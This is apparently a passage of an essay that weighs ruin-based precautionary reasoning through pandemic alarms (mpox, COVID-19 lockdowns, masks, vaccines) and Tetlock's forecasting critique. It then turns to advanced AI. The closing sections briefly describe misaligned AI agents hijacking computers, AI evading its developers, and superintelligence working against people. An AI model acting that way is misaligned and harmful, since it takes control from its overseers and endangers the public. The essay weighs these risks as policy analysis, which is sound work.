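In 2022 Bar-Yam raised the alarm about mpox through the World Health Network, a group of scientists and campaigners he had co-founded. On 22 June, when there were 3,417 confirmed cases in 58 countries, the group declared the outbreak a global pandemic (World Health Network, 2022). It warned in its press release that without action "millions of people will die", as quoted in Armedia's *The World Health Network Declares Monkeypox a Pandemic* (2022). WHO declared an emergency a month later, although its expert committee had not reached a consensus. By then WHO was tracking 16,000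 cases and five deaths, according to ASIS International's *WHO Declares Monkeypox Outbreak a 'Public Health Emergency of International Concern'* (2022).

Millions of deaths looked implausible on the evidence available that summer. In early August the World Health Network itself reported six deaths among more than 24,000 cases. At that rate, two million deaths would require eight billion infections, roughly the world's population. The network expected the disease to be deadlier once it reached children, and Bar-Yam warned that it was moving beyond men who have sex with men, who accounted for nearly all the early cases, but the outbreak remained concentrated in that group. By late August weekly new cases were falling by more than 20% worldwide, according to WHO's *Monkeypox, COVID-19 & Other Global Health Issues Virtual Press conference transcript* (2022).

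The network's proposed measures were much more modest than its forecast. It asked for widely available tests, isolation with financial support, contact tracing and targeted vaccination, but not border closures. The World Health Network's *Global Considerations for H5N1*, last reviewed in January 2025, follows the same pattern. It calls the virus "a clear and present threat" and recommends vaccines for farm workers, closer surveillance and, possibly, temporary limits on trade in animals. Bar-Yam is not among its named authors. A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to measures like these, which governments might want anyway.

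Taleb seems to have published no warning about mpox or H5N1, and Norman seems to have published none about any of the three diseases, though either may have commented on X, where old posts are hard to find. We cannot count the lack of published warnings as good judgement, because they may have thought the outbreaks harmless or simply not considered them.

### Why one success proves little

Suppose we hear an alarm and don't know what kind of reasoning produced it. It may come from a method that warns of 80% of real catastrophes and 20% of harmless outbreaks, or from a rule that warns of everything. We initially think the two are equally likely, and then the catastrophe happens.

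The discerning method had an 80% chance of giving that warning, while the indiscriminate rule was certain to give it. The correct alarm has therefore slightly lowered the probability that we are dealing with the discerning method, to 0.8 / (0.8 + 1), or 44%. A second alarm would lower it to 39% if correct and 14% if false.

Only an outbreak for which the reasoning raises no alarm could increase confidence that it can tell dangerous outbreaks from harmless ones, because an indiscriminate rule raises an alarm every time. The absence of an alarm is evidence of accuracy only if the outbreak then proves harmless.

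The note's rule would not have raised an alarm about H5N1 or Zika, so it does not raise one for every outbreak. But it excludes both by a test any health official would apply, which is whether people infect one another. The difficult decisions concern outbreaks that do spread between people, and the rule as Bar-Yam applied it would have raised an alarm for every one of those in the table. The coronavirus warning therefore cannot show that he and his co-authors could tell a coming catastrophe from an outbreak that would fade.

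People also chose this example after they knew the result. Imagine 20 commentators who each pick one of eight outbreaks at random (the seven above and the coronavirus) and warn that it will be terrible. There is a 93% chance that at least one of them picks the coronavirus, and that is the warning readers will pass around in 2020.

Philip Tetlock and two colleagues challenged Taleb to be open about how well his strategies for hedging against market crashes had performed. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) replied in *The Probability Conflation* that a single track record cannot support any general claim, and compared the demand to the anecdotes of medical charlatans. By that standard, the January note is a single case and cannot support a general claim about ruin-based reasoning either.

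### The dispute with Tetlock

The challenge came from Tetlock, Lu and Mellers in *False Dichotomy Alert*, a 2022 reply to the paper on fat tails. In that paper, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo had called forecasting tournaments a "masquerade" when people use them to assess extreme risks. Tetlock led the research programme that identified the "superforecasters" and won tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. He and his co-authors replied that they had wanted to improve intelligence analysts' answers to short-term questions and had never tried to measure extremes.

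They propose to settle the question with signal detection theory, a standard way to measure how well someone separates real signals from noise. The theory can be applied to an analyst who gives each outbreak a danger score and sounds the alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real catastrophes but also raises more false alarms. A more skilled analyst faces a better trade-off because the average scores they give to catastrophes and harmless outbreaks are further apart. In their example, these averages differ by one standard deviation for skilled forecasters and by half of one for ordinary forecasters.

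| Real catastrophes caught | Harmless outbreaks flagged by skilled forecasters | Harmless outbreaks flagged by ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

These curves are hypothetical. Tetlock and colleagues based them on tournament questions where the chance of a "yes" was roughly 10% to 90%, and they concede that forecasting skill probably shrinks towards zero as events become rarer. But the general pattern should still hold for pandemics, which means that anyone who insists on catching nearly every catastrophe will also react to nearly every threat that doesn't become one.

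Tetlock and colleagues then argue that precaution depends on probabilities its supporters leave unstated. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo admit that there are "frivolous risk claims" and limit their principle to systemic, multiplicative processes. Tetlock and colleagues doubt that this limit is enough. Critics have told worst-case stories about modified crops and about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Somebody has to decide when such a story is too improbable to act on, and that decision cannot be derived from the mathematics of fat tails. The objection is especially strong for epidemics. All contagious diseases multiply, so the test of systemic harm in Taleb and colleagues' 2014 paper does little to separate SARS from the common cold unless someone also judges how bad each is likely to get.

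The 2023 reply makes a mathematical point about what event probabilities leave out. Let *P*<sub>K</sub> be the probability that an epidemic kills more than *K* people, and let *G*<sub>K</sub> be the part of the expected death toll that comes from epidemics above that size. Taleb and colleagues write the relation between them as

*G*<sub>K</sub> = *K* · *P*<sub>K</sub> + ∫<sub>K</sub><sup>∞</sup> *P*<sub>x</sub> d*x*

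The first term treats every epidemic above the threshold as if it killed exactly *K* people. The integral adds the deaths beyond *K*, and with a fat tail it can be much larger than the first term. If *K* is one million and there is a 2% chance of exceeding it, the first term is 20,000 expected deaths. If the tail falls as a power law with an exponent of 3, the integral adds 10,000. With an exponent of 1.1 it adds 200,000, so two forecasters who agree on the 2% could still differ sevenfold on the expected loss.

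Small errors in a probability also become large errors in severity. Under a power law, the severity *K* is proportional to the probability *P*<sub>K</sub> raised to the power −1/α. With the α of 0.62 that Cirillo and Taleb estimated for pandemics on their stretched scale, halving the probability triples the size of the corresponding epidemic.

Taleb and colleagues conclude that "false positive" is a useful term in medicine but not in insurance. They are partly right, since a family whose house never burns down was not wrong to insure it. But the family compared the premium with the loss, and the insurer set the premium by estimating how often houses burn. The formula for *G*<sub>K</sub> also consists of probabilities, one for every possible size of epidemic. The reply therefore shows that a single probability is not enough, but it leaves most of Tetlock's charge unanswered. A health minister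 deciding whether to suspend flights still needs some idea of how likely the bad outcomes are.

Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining an estimate from 15% to 17% would help anyone in practice. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. Both examples are reasonable, and whether the new estimate matters depends on the threshold for acting. If a travel ban would prevent a tenth of a $5.7 trillion loss, the threshold is about 6%. The president should therefore change course when the estimate rises from 1% to 10%, but refining 15% to 17% makes no difference because both are already above the threshold.

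### How many false alarms are worth it?

The best defence of frequent alarms is that catastrophes cost so much more than precautions. On the figures in Peter Navarro's memo, a year-long ban costs $34.6 billion and a severe pandemic costs $5.7 trillion. If the ban always worked, one correct alarm would pay for about 165 false ones. If it worked one time in ten, a correct alarm would still pay for about 16 on average. Both numbers are well above the two to five false alarms in the record of recent outbreaks.

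If a government could recognise a false alarm within a month, each one would cost only $2.9 billion, and the government could afford more than 180 of them even if the ban worked one time in ten. Recognising a false alarm would often take longer, though. The Ebola epidemic lasted about two years, and nobody could have been sure after the first month that it would stay in West Africa.

The number of alarms worth acting on falls quickly as measures become more expensive. A $200 billion package of domestic restrictions is worth its cost at up to about 28 alarms per success if it always works, but at fewer than three if it works one time in ten. The arithmetic supports the note's limits on travel much more strongly than its drastic cuts in people's contacts.

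The number of extra false alarms for each *additional* success also matters. Suppose that 5 of every 100 outbreaks would become catastrophes, and that Tetlock's skilled forecasters decide when to sound the alarm.

| Share of catastrophes caught | Catastrophes caught, out of 5 | False alarms, out of 95 | Extra false alarms per extra catastrophe caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 15 | 6 |
| 84% | 4.2 | 48 | 19 |
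| 99% | 5.0 | 86 | 51 |

A ban that always works justifies the most sensitive setting, since 51 false alarms is far below 165. If the ban works only one time in ten, the government should settle for catching somewhat more than half of the catastrophes, because beyond that point each extra one caught brings more than 16 false alarms. This policy falls far short of refusing every risk of ruin, but it still means accepting several false alarms for every real one, so an official who has raised three false alarms in a row may have been setting the threshold correctly.

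### What repeated alarms do to trust

All these sums depend on people responding to the tenth alarm as they did to the first. The aftermath of 2009 gives some reason to doubt that they would. Mindplex quotes Richard Schabas, a former chief medical officer of Ontario, calling WHO "the World Hysteria Organization". Wolfgang Wodarg, who chaired the health committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, accused drug companies of influencing officials to alarm governments. Fiona Godlee, the editor of the British Medical Journal, wrote that countries such as France and Britain were trying to get out of vaccine contracts and were left with huge piles of unused drugs. She added that drug companies had earned $7 billion to $10 billion from the vaccines alone.

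On 3 March 2020, the American radio host Dennis Prager used the same joke about WHO's name to dismiss the coronavirus. He listed SARS and swine flu as earlier cases of hysteria and said that only six people in the United States had died of the new disease. The American death toll passed 100,000 within three months.

This is evidence that critics remember false alarms and use them. It does not show how many people they persuaded, or that any government acted later because of 2009. Some of the anger also came from the finding by Godlee's journal that experts who advised WHO had financial ties to drug companies, which WHO had not properly disclosed. That finding would have damaged trust even if the pandemic had been severe.

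Still, even a modest loss of trust greatly lowers the break-even number of false alarms. If each false alarm makes the next response 10% less effective because fewer people comply, a ban that would otherwise have justified about 165 false alarms justifies about 20. One that works a tenth as well justifies about 7 instead of 16. The 10% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure.

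Frequent border closures may also discourage countries from reporting outbreaks. Tom Frieden, who directed the CDC during the Ebola epidemic, gave this as one reason for opposing a travel ban. Bar-Yam replied that governments could arrange screening with the affected countries, which would make it less of a punishment. That might work for Ebola, because doctors knew the disease and its incubation period, but it would be harder in the first days of an unknown outbreak, when other countries most need the affected country to report what it knows.

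Outbreaks that fade can also leave people better prepared rather than complacent. Researchers credit Taiwan's speed in January 2020 largely to its experience of SARS, which Prager had dismissed as hysteria. After MERS, South Korea changed its laws so that laboratories could quickly start using new tests in an emergency, and those tests helped it control the coronavirus.

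## Did the same principle give clear advice once the pandemic had spread?

By March 2020 the virus was spreading inside dozens of countries, most of which could no longer hope to keep it out. Their governments had to choose between measures that each carried serious risks. Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb continued to give advice, and their principle worked fairly well as an argument for cheap measures that were easy to reverse. But it could support opposite conclusions on lockdowns and vaccines, depending on which danger someone treated as a threat of ruin.

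### Herd immunity and masks

On 25 March, two days after Britain's lockdown began, Taleb and Bar-Yam attacked the government's earlier approach in the Guardian. They objected mainly to herd immunity, the idea that the epidemic would stop once enough people had caught the virus and recovered. They considered this equivalent to doing nothing. They argued that no government could make sure only young people caught the virus, and that nobody knew whether immunity would last. In their view, that left a lockdown with intensive testing and contact tracing.

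They were right about herd immunity, but an official could have reached the same conclusion from a simple estimate of deaths. If 60% of Britain's 67 million people had caught a virus that killed 0.6% of those it infected, about 240,000 people would have died, even with enough hospital beds for everybody. A day after the Guardian article, Cass Sunstein (2020) also supported strict measures in *This Time the Numbers Show We Can’t Be Too Careful*. Sunstein, a legal scholar who defends cost-benefit analysis and has long criticized the precautionary principle, concluded that on the most reasonable assumptions the benefits of aggressive social distancing greatly exceeded the cost.

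Masks soon became one of Taleb's main recommendations, although the January note does not mention them. Taleb (2020) argued in *The Masks Masquerade*, a June essay, that health agencies had overlooked the combined effect of two masks. Suppose a mask lets through a fraction *p* of the virus in either direction. The infected person's mask reduces what gets out, and the other person's mask reduces what gets in, so the reproduction number falls from R0 to *p*²R0. If *p* is a quarter, an R0 of 5 falls to about 0.3, compared with 1.25 if only one person wears a mask.

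This assumes everybody wears a mask at every encounter. If only a share *m* of people do, and they mix at random with the rest, the reproduction number is R0(1 − *m*(1 − *p*))². With half the population in masks, it falls only from 5 to about 2, and the epidemic keeps growing. The formula also assumes the second mask works as well as the first, but the particles that escape one mask are probably those most likely to get through another.

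Taleb added that halving a person's exposure to the virus should more than halve the risk of infection, because the risk follows an S-shaped curve and most encounters fall on its lower part. He offered no measurements to support this. In a simpler model, where each virus particle has the same small chance of starting an infection, the risk falls proportionally less than the exposure. For example, reducing exposure by three-quarters lowers a 50% risk to about 16%, a fall of about two-thirds.

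Some of the evidence was also weaker than Taleb suggested. Two infected hairdressers and their 140 clients had worn masks, and no client was known to have caught the virus. Taleb concluded that the risk in such a setting was "safely below 1%". But if the risk had been 1% per client, there would have been a 24% chance that none of the 140 caught it.

His better argument was that people should not wait for proof. Nobody can prove that locking the door tonight will prevent a burglary, he wrote, but people lock it anyway. This argument is a good reason to wear a mask, which costs little and is easy to remove, but it is less helpful for choosing among unproven protections. Under a repost of the essay on Naked Capitalism, one reader made a similar argument for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that large trials later found did not help COVID-19 patients. Seeing why the mask was a better bet than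 the drug requires estimating the likely benefits and harms of each.

### When should a lockdown end?

In their July 2020 paper, Taleb and colleagues recommended preventing superspreading events, quarantining travellers from far away, and taking cheap steps such as wearing masks. They called lockdowns "the price of avoiding early traveler quarantines and border monitoring". They wrote that a temporary lockdown could help at the start of an outbreak by allowing time to trace infections and study the disease, but warned that it could do lasting damage and restrict personal freedom too much.

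They pointed to the Mediterranean world of the 1830s as a model, where travellers crossing into Ottoman territory routinely spent days in quarantine even when no epidemic threatened. Historical records include quarantines of nine days for ordinary travellers and fifteen for merchants. They thought economies had absorbed the cost because people knew they could not risk another great plague.

This is clear advice about preparing for the next pandemic, but it was less useful to a government that had already missed its chance to stop the virus at the border and needed to know how long to keep schools closed. Taleb and colleagues denied that learning more about the disease made its tail thinner. They compared relaxing precautions with cutting back on aircraft safety because few planes had crashed lately. Read literally, that comparison and their demand for "evidence of no harm" give no condition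 under which a lockdown could end. They plainly did not want permanent lockdowns, so deciding when to end one required a judgement about costs.

They made such a judgement themselves when they discussed the economy, and their argument was sound but belongs to cost-benefit analysis. Restaurants lost many customers in Sweden, which had no lockdown, and by a New York rule of thumb a 15% fall in revenue is enough to close a restaurant for good. Much of the economic damage would therefore have happened anyway, so it is a mistake to blame the restrictions for all of it.

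In December 2021 it was still hard to know when to relax precautions. Taleb (2021), in *No, Covid 19 Is Not an Old Person Problem*, argued that they should not be dropped just because the virus mostly killed old people. He replied that heart disease and cancer also mostly kill old people, and that a society that gives up its elderly shortens the lives of everyone who expects to grow old. He also warned that about 800,000 Americans had died even with all the precautions, and that the effect could be more than three or five times as large if everybody caught the virus.

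That would have meant at least 2.4 million deaths. The United States had recorded about 1.1 million by May 2023, when most Americans had caught the virus at least once. Taleb multiplied as if future infections would be as deadly as past ones, but vaccines, earlier infections and the milder Omicron variant had lowered the risk. His ethical argument does not depend on the forecast, but the decision about which precautions to keep depended on how dangerous an infection was by then.

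### Bar-Yam's campaign for elimination

Bar-Yam wanted to stop transmission altogether. In February 2020 he founded EndCoronavirus.org, a network of thousands of volunteers, according to Mateus's 2021 interview for the World Socialist Web Site, *Dr. Yaneer Bar-Yam on the COVID-19 pandemic*. *The World Health Network*, an October 2021 letter to the Lancet by Bar-Yam, Gurdasani and colleagues, said that countries outside Asia and the Pacific could still work towards elimination. The campaigners used "elimination" to mean getting cases low enough that no community transmission occurred for long periods, according to ISRAEL21c's *Israelis join new World Health Network to eliminate Covid*.

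The ruin argument was still part of Bar-Yam's reasoning. He told Philippe (2022), in the interview *COVID-19*, that if people did not stop such outbreaks, "we will certainly go extinct and it won't take very long". If that were true, almost any sacrifice to eliminate the virus would be justified. But he also defended elimination on practical grounds, saying that New Zealand and Australia had done better for two years on deaths, economic output and even freedom of movement.

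Bar-Yam correctly argued that Omicron had made elimination easier in one respect. Because infected people passed it on sooner, cases would also fall sooner once each patient infected fewer than one other person. If each patient infects 0.8 others, cases take about 31 rounds of infection to fall a thousandfold, which is 155 days if a round lasts five days and 93 days if it lasts three. The hard part is getting below one, because a country must block 89% of transmission if each patient would otherwise infect nine people, compared with 67% if each would infect three. Bar-Yam was counting on cheap mass testing to achieve this, and he admitted that elimination would be immensely difficult for a country acting alone.

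Israel had already made such progress and quickly lost it. On 14 June 2021, Bar-Yam wrote on the New England Complex Systems Institute's website that the country was close to elimination, with about five locally acquired cases a day. By early September, after the Delta variant arrived, Israel was recording around 10,000 cases a day.

By January 2022, Bar-Yam and Taleb had some disagreements, which they acknowledged in the title of a recording from that month, *Conversation with Yaneer on Covid with mild disagreements*. In November 2022, Bar-Yam and many other experts signed *A multinational Delphi consensus to end the COVID-19 public health threat* (Lazarus, Romero and colleagues, 2022). The goal in its title, ending the public health threat, is more modest than ending transmission.

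### The objection that precaution forbids everything

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so someone who applies the principle consistently ends up "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". He thought people believed the principle was useful only because they looked at some of the risks and ignored the others. For example, a person who notices the danger of a new drug but not the disease it treats will think that precaution means refusing the drug.

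In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein criticizes a principle that shifts the burden of proof to whoever creates a risk, even when the harm is neither serious nor irreversible. The 2014 principle also shifts the burden of proof, but only for harm that is systemic and irreversible. Taleb and colleagues made this point in their reply to Sunstein, accusing him of failing to separate local harm from global ruin. Their principle does give an answer when only one of two options threatens ruin.

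The reply works only when people agree on which options threaten ruin. The table applies the 2014 rule to a choice between letting the virus spread and using a measure against it, such as a lockdown or vaccine.

| Does the virus threaten ruin? | Does the measure threaten ruin? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Use the measure, whatever it costs |
| No | Yes | Refuse the measure, whatever it would save |
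| Yes | Yes | Both options are forbidden |
| No | No | Weigh the costs and benefits |

Lockdowns fit the last row best. They did systemic harm because many countries with interdependent economies imposed them at once, but countries mostly recovered. The coronavirus was also a disaster from which humanity could recover. The rule does not determine which row is correct, so someone who thinks only lockdowns might have set off an irreversible collapse would choose the second row, and someone who thinks only the virus might have done so would choose the first.

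### Vaccines

People on both sides of the vaccine dispute used all of this reasoning. The blogger at Hennessy's View asked whether mRNA vaccines, which give cells genetic instructions for making a viral protein, introduced at least as much uncertainty as the virus. He quoted Taleb's own warnings about doctors who intervene too much and his advice that removing something is better than adding something. The post also makes false claims, including that the vaccine is more likely than the virus to cause human extinction, but its charge of inconsistency deserves an answer.

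A vaccine sceptic could find support in the 2014 paper. Taleb and colleagues objected to genetically modified crops partly because nearly everybody eats them, so an undiscovered health danger would reach nearly everybody. They also refused to count the risk of famine in the crops' favour, comparing that argument to urging poor people to play Russian roulette. The sceptic could raise the same objection to a new vaccine for billions of people, and refuse to count deaths from the virus in its favour. Taleb and colleagues had exempted vaccines in a single sentence, without explaining why they posed no systemic risk.

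Geert Vanden Bossche, a former vaccine developer, saw a systemic risk for a different reason. In March 2021 he warned that mass vaccination would breed ever more transmissible variants and end in a global catastrophe, according to Science-Based Medicine's rebuttal, *Countering Geert Vanden Bossche's dubious viral open letter*. Commenters on Taleb's December essay raised a related worry about Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens. Vaccinated chickens survive strains that used to kill their hosts too quickly to spread, and pass them on to unvaccinated birds.

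The mechanism is real, but it fits the coronavirus poorly. Most transmission happened well before patients died, so keeping them alive gave the virus few extra chances to spread. Variants can also arise in unvaccinated people, and Alpha and Delta both emerged before mass vaccination in the countries where scientists first found them. Because both sides could describe a danger that multiplies, answering the argument required facts about this particular virus.

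Taleb's defence of vaccination had two parts. In *Covid Risk Conversation*, a video, he and Bar-Yam argued that the dangers of vaccines "do not scale" because side effects, unlike infections, do not spread from person to person. That difference is real, but a defect could still harm many recipients independently. The second part was that several unrelated designs were in use around the world, including vaccines made from killed virus, which limited how many people any one defect could reach. The 2014 paper recommends spreading exposure in the same way.

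The other part was statistical. In *How to Look at the Risks of Covid Vaccines?* (2022), Taleb said that no earlier product had been monitored on such a scale, and that a huge sample reveals delayed effects early. One gambler may wait a long time to win eight times in a row, but among eight billion players, somebody does it every day. Suppose one in 10,000 recipients will develop an illness after an average delay of ten years, with the same chance of onset in every month. Among 100 million recipients, about 80 would fall ill in the first month.

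Monitoring worked roughly like this for one side effect. In April 2021 American regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after finding six cases of a rare clotting disorder among nearly seven million recipients. But the argument fails for a harm that doesn't appear until, say, the fifth year after vaccination, because no sample is large enough to reveal it in the first year. To rule out such a harm, scientists had to rely on what they knew about how vaccines act in the body.

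### What people could reverse, and what they had to estimate

Precaution was most useful when one choice could be reversed later and the other could not. The Incidental Economist's *The Option-Preserving Value of Social Distancing*, an article from the first weeks of the American epidemic, notes that estimates of the fatality rate ran from 0.01% to 4%, which made a firm cost-benefit analysis nearly impossible, but it still favours strict distancing in the short term to keep options open. A government can end distancing next month if the virus turns out to be mild, but it cannot undo a month of infections. The same reasoning supports masks and traveller quarantines. It weakens as a lockdown goes on, because lost schooling and failed businesses are also hard to reverse.

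Vaccination is irreversible for the person who receives it, but a government can begin with the people most at risk and stop if problems appear. How far to extend it then depends on how many deaths it would prevent and how many it would cause. Suppose half of unvaccinated people would catch the virus and the vaccine prevents 80% of the resulting deaths. At an infection fatality rate of 0.65%, the vaccine saves about one life per 400 recipients, so it would have to kill more than one in 400 to do more harm than good. For children, at a rate of 0.007%, the break-even point is about one in 36,000, leaving aside long illness and the protection of others.

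A trial with 20,000 vaccinated volunteers would easily detect a vaccine that killed one in 400 recipients, since about 50 volunteers would die. If the vaccine killed one in 36,000, there would be a 57% chance that nobody in the trial died of it. Regulators could therefore recommend the vaccine to older adults on the trial results alone, but for healthy children they needed data from far more recipients.

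## What carries over from the coronavirus to advanced AI?

Writers on artificial intelligence began drawing lessons from the pandemic within months of its start. Most of them ask how well governments respond to a warning, not whether Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb gave a good reason for their warning. To judge that reason, we have to compare the two dangers. The ruin argument fits AI better than it fitted the virus in some respects and worse in others.

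### What writers on AI have concluded

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, made one of the earliest comparisons in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), which considers a future in which AI transforms the world gradually. By the definition she uses, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. That would mean growth of about 19% a year at first, and 100% later.

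Krakovna argued that, in the pandemic, most institutions wasted the same advantages that many people expected to make a slow AI takeoff safer. These were the chances to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. Their experience with SARS did not prepare them for a virus that spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, yet most failed to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. Some people were still calling the virus "overblown" in March 2020, so anyone who acted in time risked looking hysterical. Krakovna expected the same problems with AI.

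The comparison is loose, since governments had weeks to respond to the virus and would have years in a slow takeoff. Their failure to prepare in the decades before 2020 is probably the closer parallel. A later comment on the post, apparently Krakovna's own, is slightly more hopeful because governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. This suggests that institutions improve with practice, at least when responding to warnings they have seen before. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a forum post from later in the pandemic, argues that earlier comparisons were made too soon to cover the whole response.

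Since 2020, AI has advanced very quickly without large effects on economic output, so a slow takeoff in Krakovna's sense has not begun, and output may be a poor signal of when to worry. The danger has also become harder to dismiss as a fringe concern. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called AI's "exponential" progress a warning sign and asked for a slowdown.

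Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that even a clear shock may not help. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they give the example of research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Nobody knows whether such research caused the pandemic. They argue that even a remote chance that it had killed millions was reason enough to ban the riskiest experiments, but in August 2025 the work was continuing largely unrestricted. They acknowledge in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

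Their argument for a ban is a cost-benefit analysis, and they call it one. They say that few researchers do this work and that its benefits so far have been negligible, but that continuing might make sense if it produced extraordinary cures and laboratories leaked less. The January note told governments not to do this kind of weighing.

The record is also less bleak than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. South Korea's reforms after MERS and Taiwan's after SARS helped them in 2020. But those reforms responded to an earlier threat of the same kind, which is less encouraging for AI.

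Roger Bate draws the opposite lesson, that governments did too much. In *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, he argues that officials justified extreme measures with worst-case models, treated dissent as a moral failing and rarely admitted mistakes. He fears that alarm about AI will lead to permanent emergency control over computing, research and information. The essay comes from the Brownstone Institute, a think tank founded by critics of lockdowns, where Bate is a fellow.

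Bate is right that many governments did not examine the costs of their policies. His claim that they rarely give up emergency powers willingly fits the pandemic less well, because nearly all had dropped lockdowns and border closures by 2023. He also trusts liability, competition and reputation to restrain private companies, but competition is one of the main reasons AI companies hurry, and nobody could sue a company after human extinction.

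Britain did too little in February 2020 and then kept children out of school for months, which supports both those who warn against acting late and those who warn against excessive measures. The delay contributed to the school closures. The pandemic is therefore a reason to take limited measures early, but it doesn't show which measures would reduce the danger from AI.

### A danger that people choose to build

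The 2014 precautionary principle put the burden of proof on a technology's supporters. That rule suited genetically modified crops better than a virus, which no government could refuse. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task, resembles the crops because it will exist only if somebody builds it. Refusing to build it adds no new intervention in a complex system, the kind of action the 2014 paper warned against.

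Many people already argue this way. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* had earlier listed a similar option, halting some kinds of work until strong confidence in their safety is possible, and noted that this might end some systems permanently.

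In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) puts the burden of proof on the other side. He believes it is possible to build AI safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The difference matters because the evidence on current models is weak. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which models pursue goals that nobody intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have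 detected a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

An official who requires near-certainty of safety would stop Anthropic based on these findings, while one who acts on the best estimate would let it continue. In January 2020, officials could reach the same decision about a travel ban using either standard.

Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This is a fair objection to the ruin argument, because repeated exposure makes ruin certain only if the risk does not shrink fast enough. But METR called the risk low because the models could not yet do enough damage, and that reason weakens as they improve. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 10,000 for one generation of models, and doubled with each new generation because safety work did not keep up, the total risk over ten generations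 would be about 10%.

### Growth without a death rate

Early in the pandemic, researchers could estimate deaths from the measured growth rate of infections and a fatality rate. Both rates were uncertain, but the method was sound. People can also measure the growth of AI capabilities, and they have usually underestimated it.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054.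 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. Superforecasters had also underestimated the spread of the coronavirus in February 2020. Two examples do not establish a rule, but both involve rapid growth, where a small error in the rate soon becomes a large error in the result.

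The note's point about uncertainty therefore carries over to AI capabilities. Suppose the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles either two or four times a year, with equal probability. After two years it will have grown either 16-fold or 256-fold, for an average of 136-fold. If it were certain to double three times a year, it would grow 64-fold, so uncertainty about the rate roughly doubles the expected growth.

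Nobody has a number for AI that corresponds to the coronavirus's fatality rate. An AI that can complete tasks twice as long might be no more likely to cause a catastrophe, or it might be a hundred times more likely once it can evade its developers. Todd points out that the forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics were right that it would not yet have large effects on output or employment. Rapid progress on tests has therefore not brought equally rapid consequences.

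We also have no past events from which to estimate the risk from superintelligence. Cirillo and Taleb could fit a curve to 72 epidemics, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues could use 200,000 years of human survival to put an upper bound on the risk of extinction from natural causes. By contrast, calling the risk from superintelligence "fat-tailed" is a guess about a distribution from which we have no observations.

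The missing record helps the ruin argument in one way, because no history of survival counts against the danger from superintelligence. People had survived so many natural viruses that it was hard to present one as a threat of extinction. Bate recalls that people once feared railways, bicycles and electricity, and that those fears faded. This is a reason to discount alarm about new technologies in general, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that could kill everyone, since nobody would have survived to list a fear of extinction that came true.

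### Whether people could recover

The coronavirus was never likely to cause ruin, but losing control of a superintelligence might. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that once such a system is working against people, humanity has in effect already lost. A virus that kills its hosts runs out of them, and isolated groups survive, whereas a system that planned ahead could look for the survivors or keep them from rebuilding. If the danger is real, it fits the definition of ruin much better than any natural pandemic does.

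Whether advanced AI poses a risk of ruin remains in dispute, and many harms from AI would be recoverable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a severe loss, but it is smaller than the $5.7 trillion that Peter Navarro expected from a bad pandemic, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can deal with it. The ruin argument applies only to outcomes such as extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who use it for AI in general repeat the note's mistake of extending it to a disaster that humanity could survive.

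Some of the precautions might be irreversible too. If governments built a permanent system of control over computing, as Bate fears, it could be very hard to remove, especially if officials used AI to run it. A pause with a fixed end date would be much less worrying in this respect than indefinite emergency powers. The 2014 rule doesn't resolve the choice when both options threaten ruin, so an official would have to judge which threat was more likely.

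### How long it lasts and who has to join

A government could suspend flights for a month and learn a good deal during that time. Even a country that tried to keep the virus out for as long as possible was waiting for vaccines, which arrived in about a year. The ban proposed in October 2025 has no comparable end point, because nobody knows when or whether scientists will agree that superintelligence is safe.

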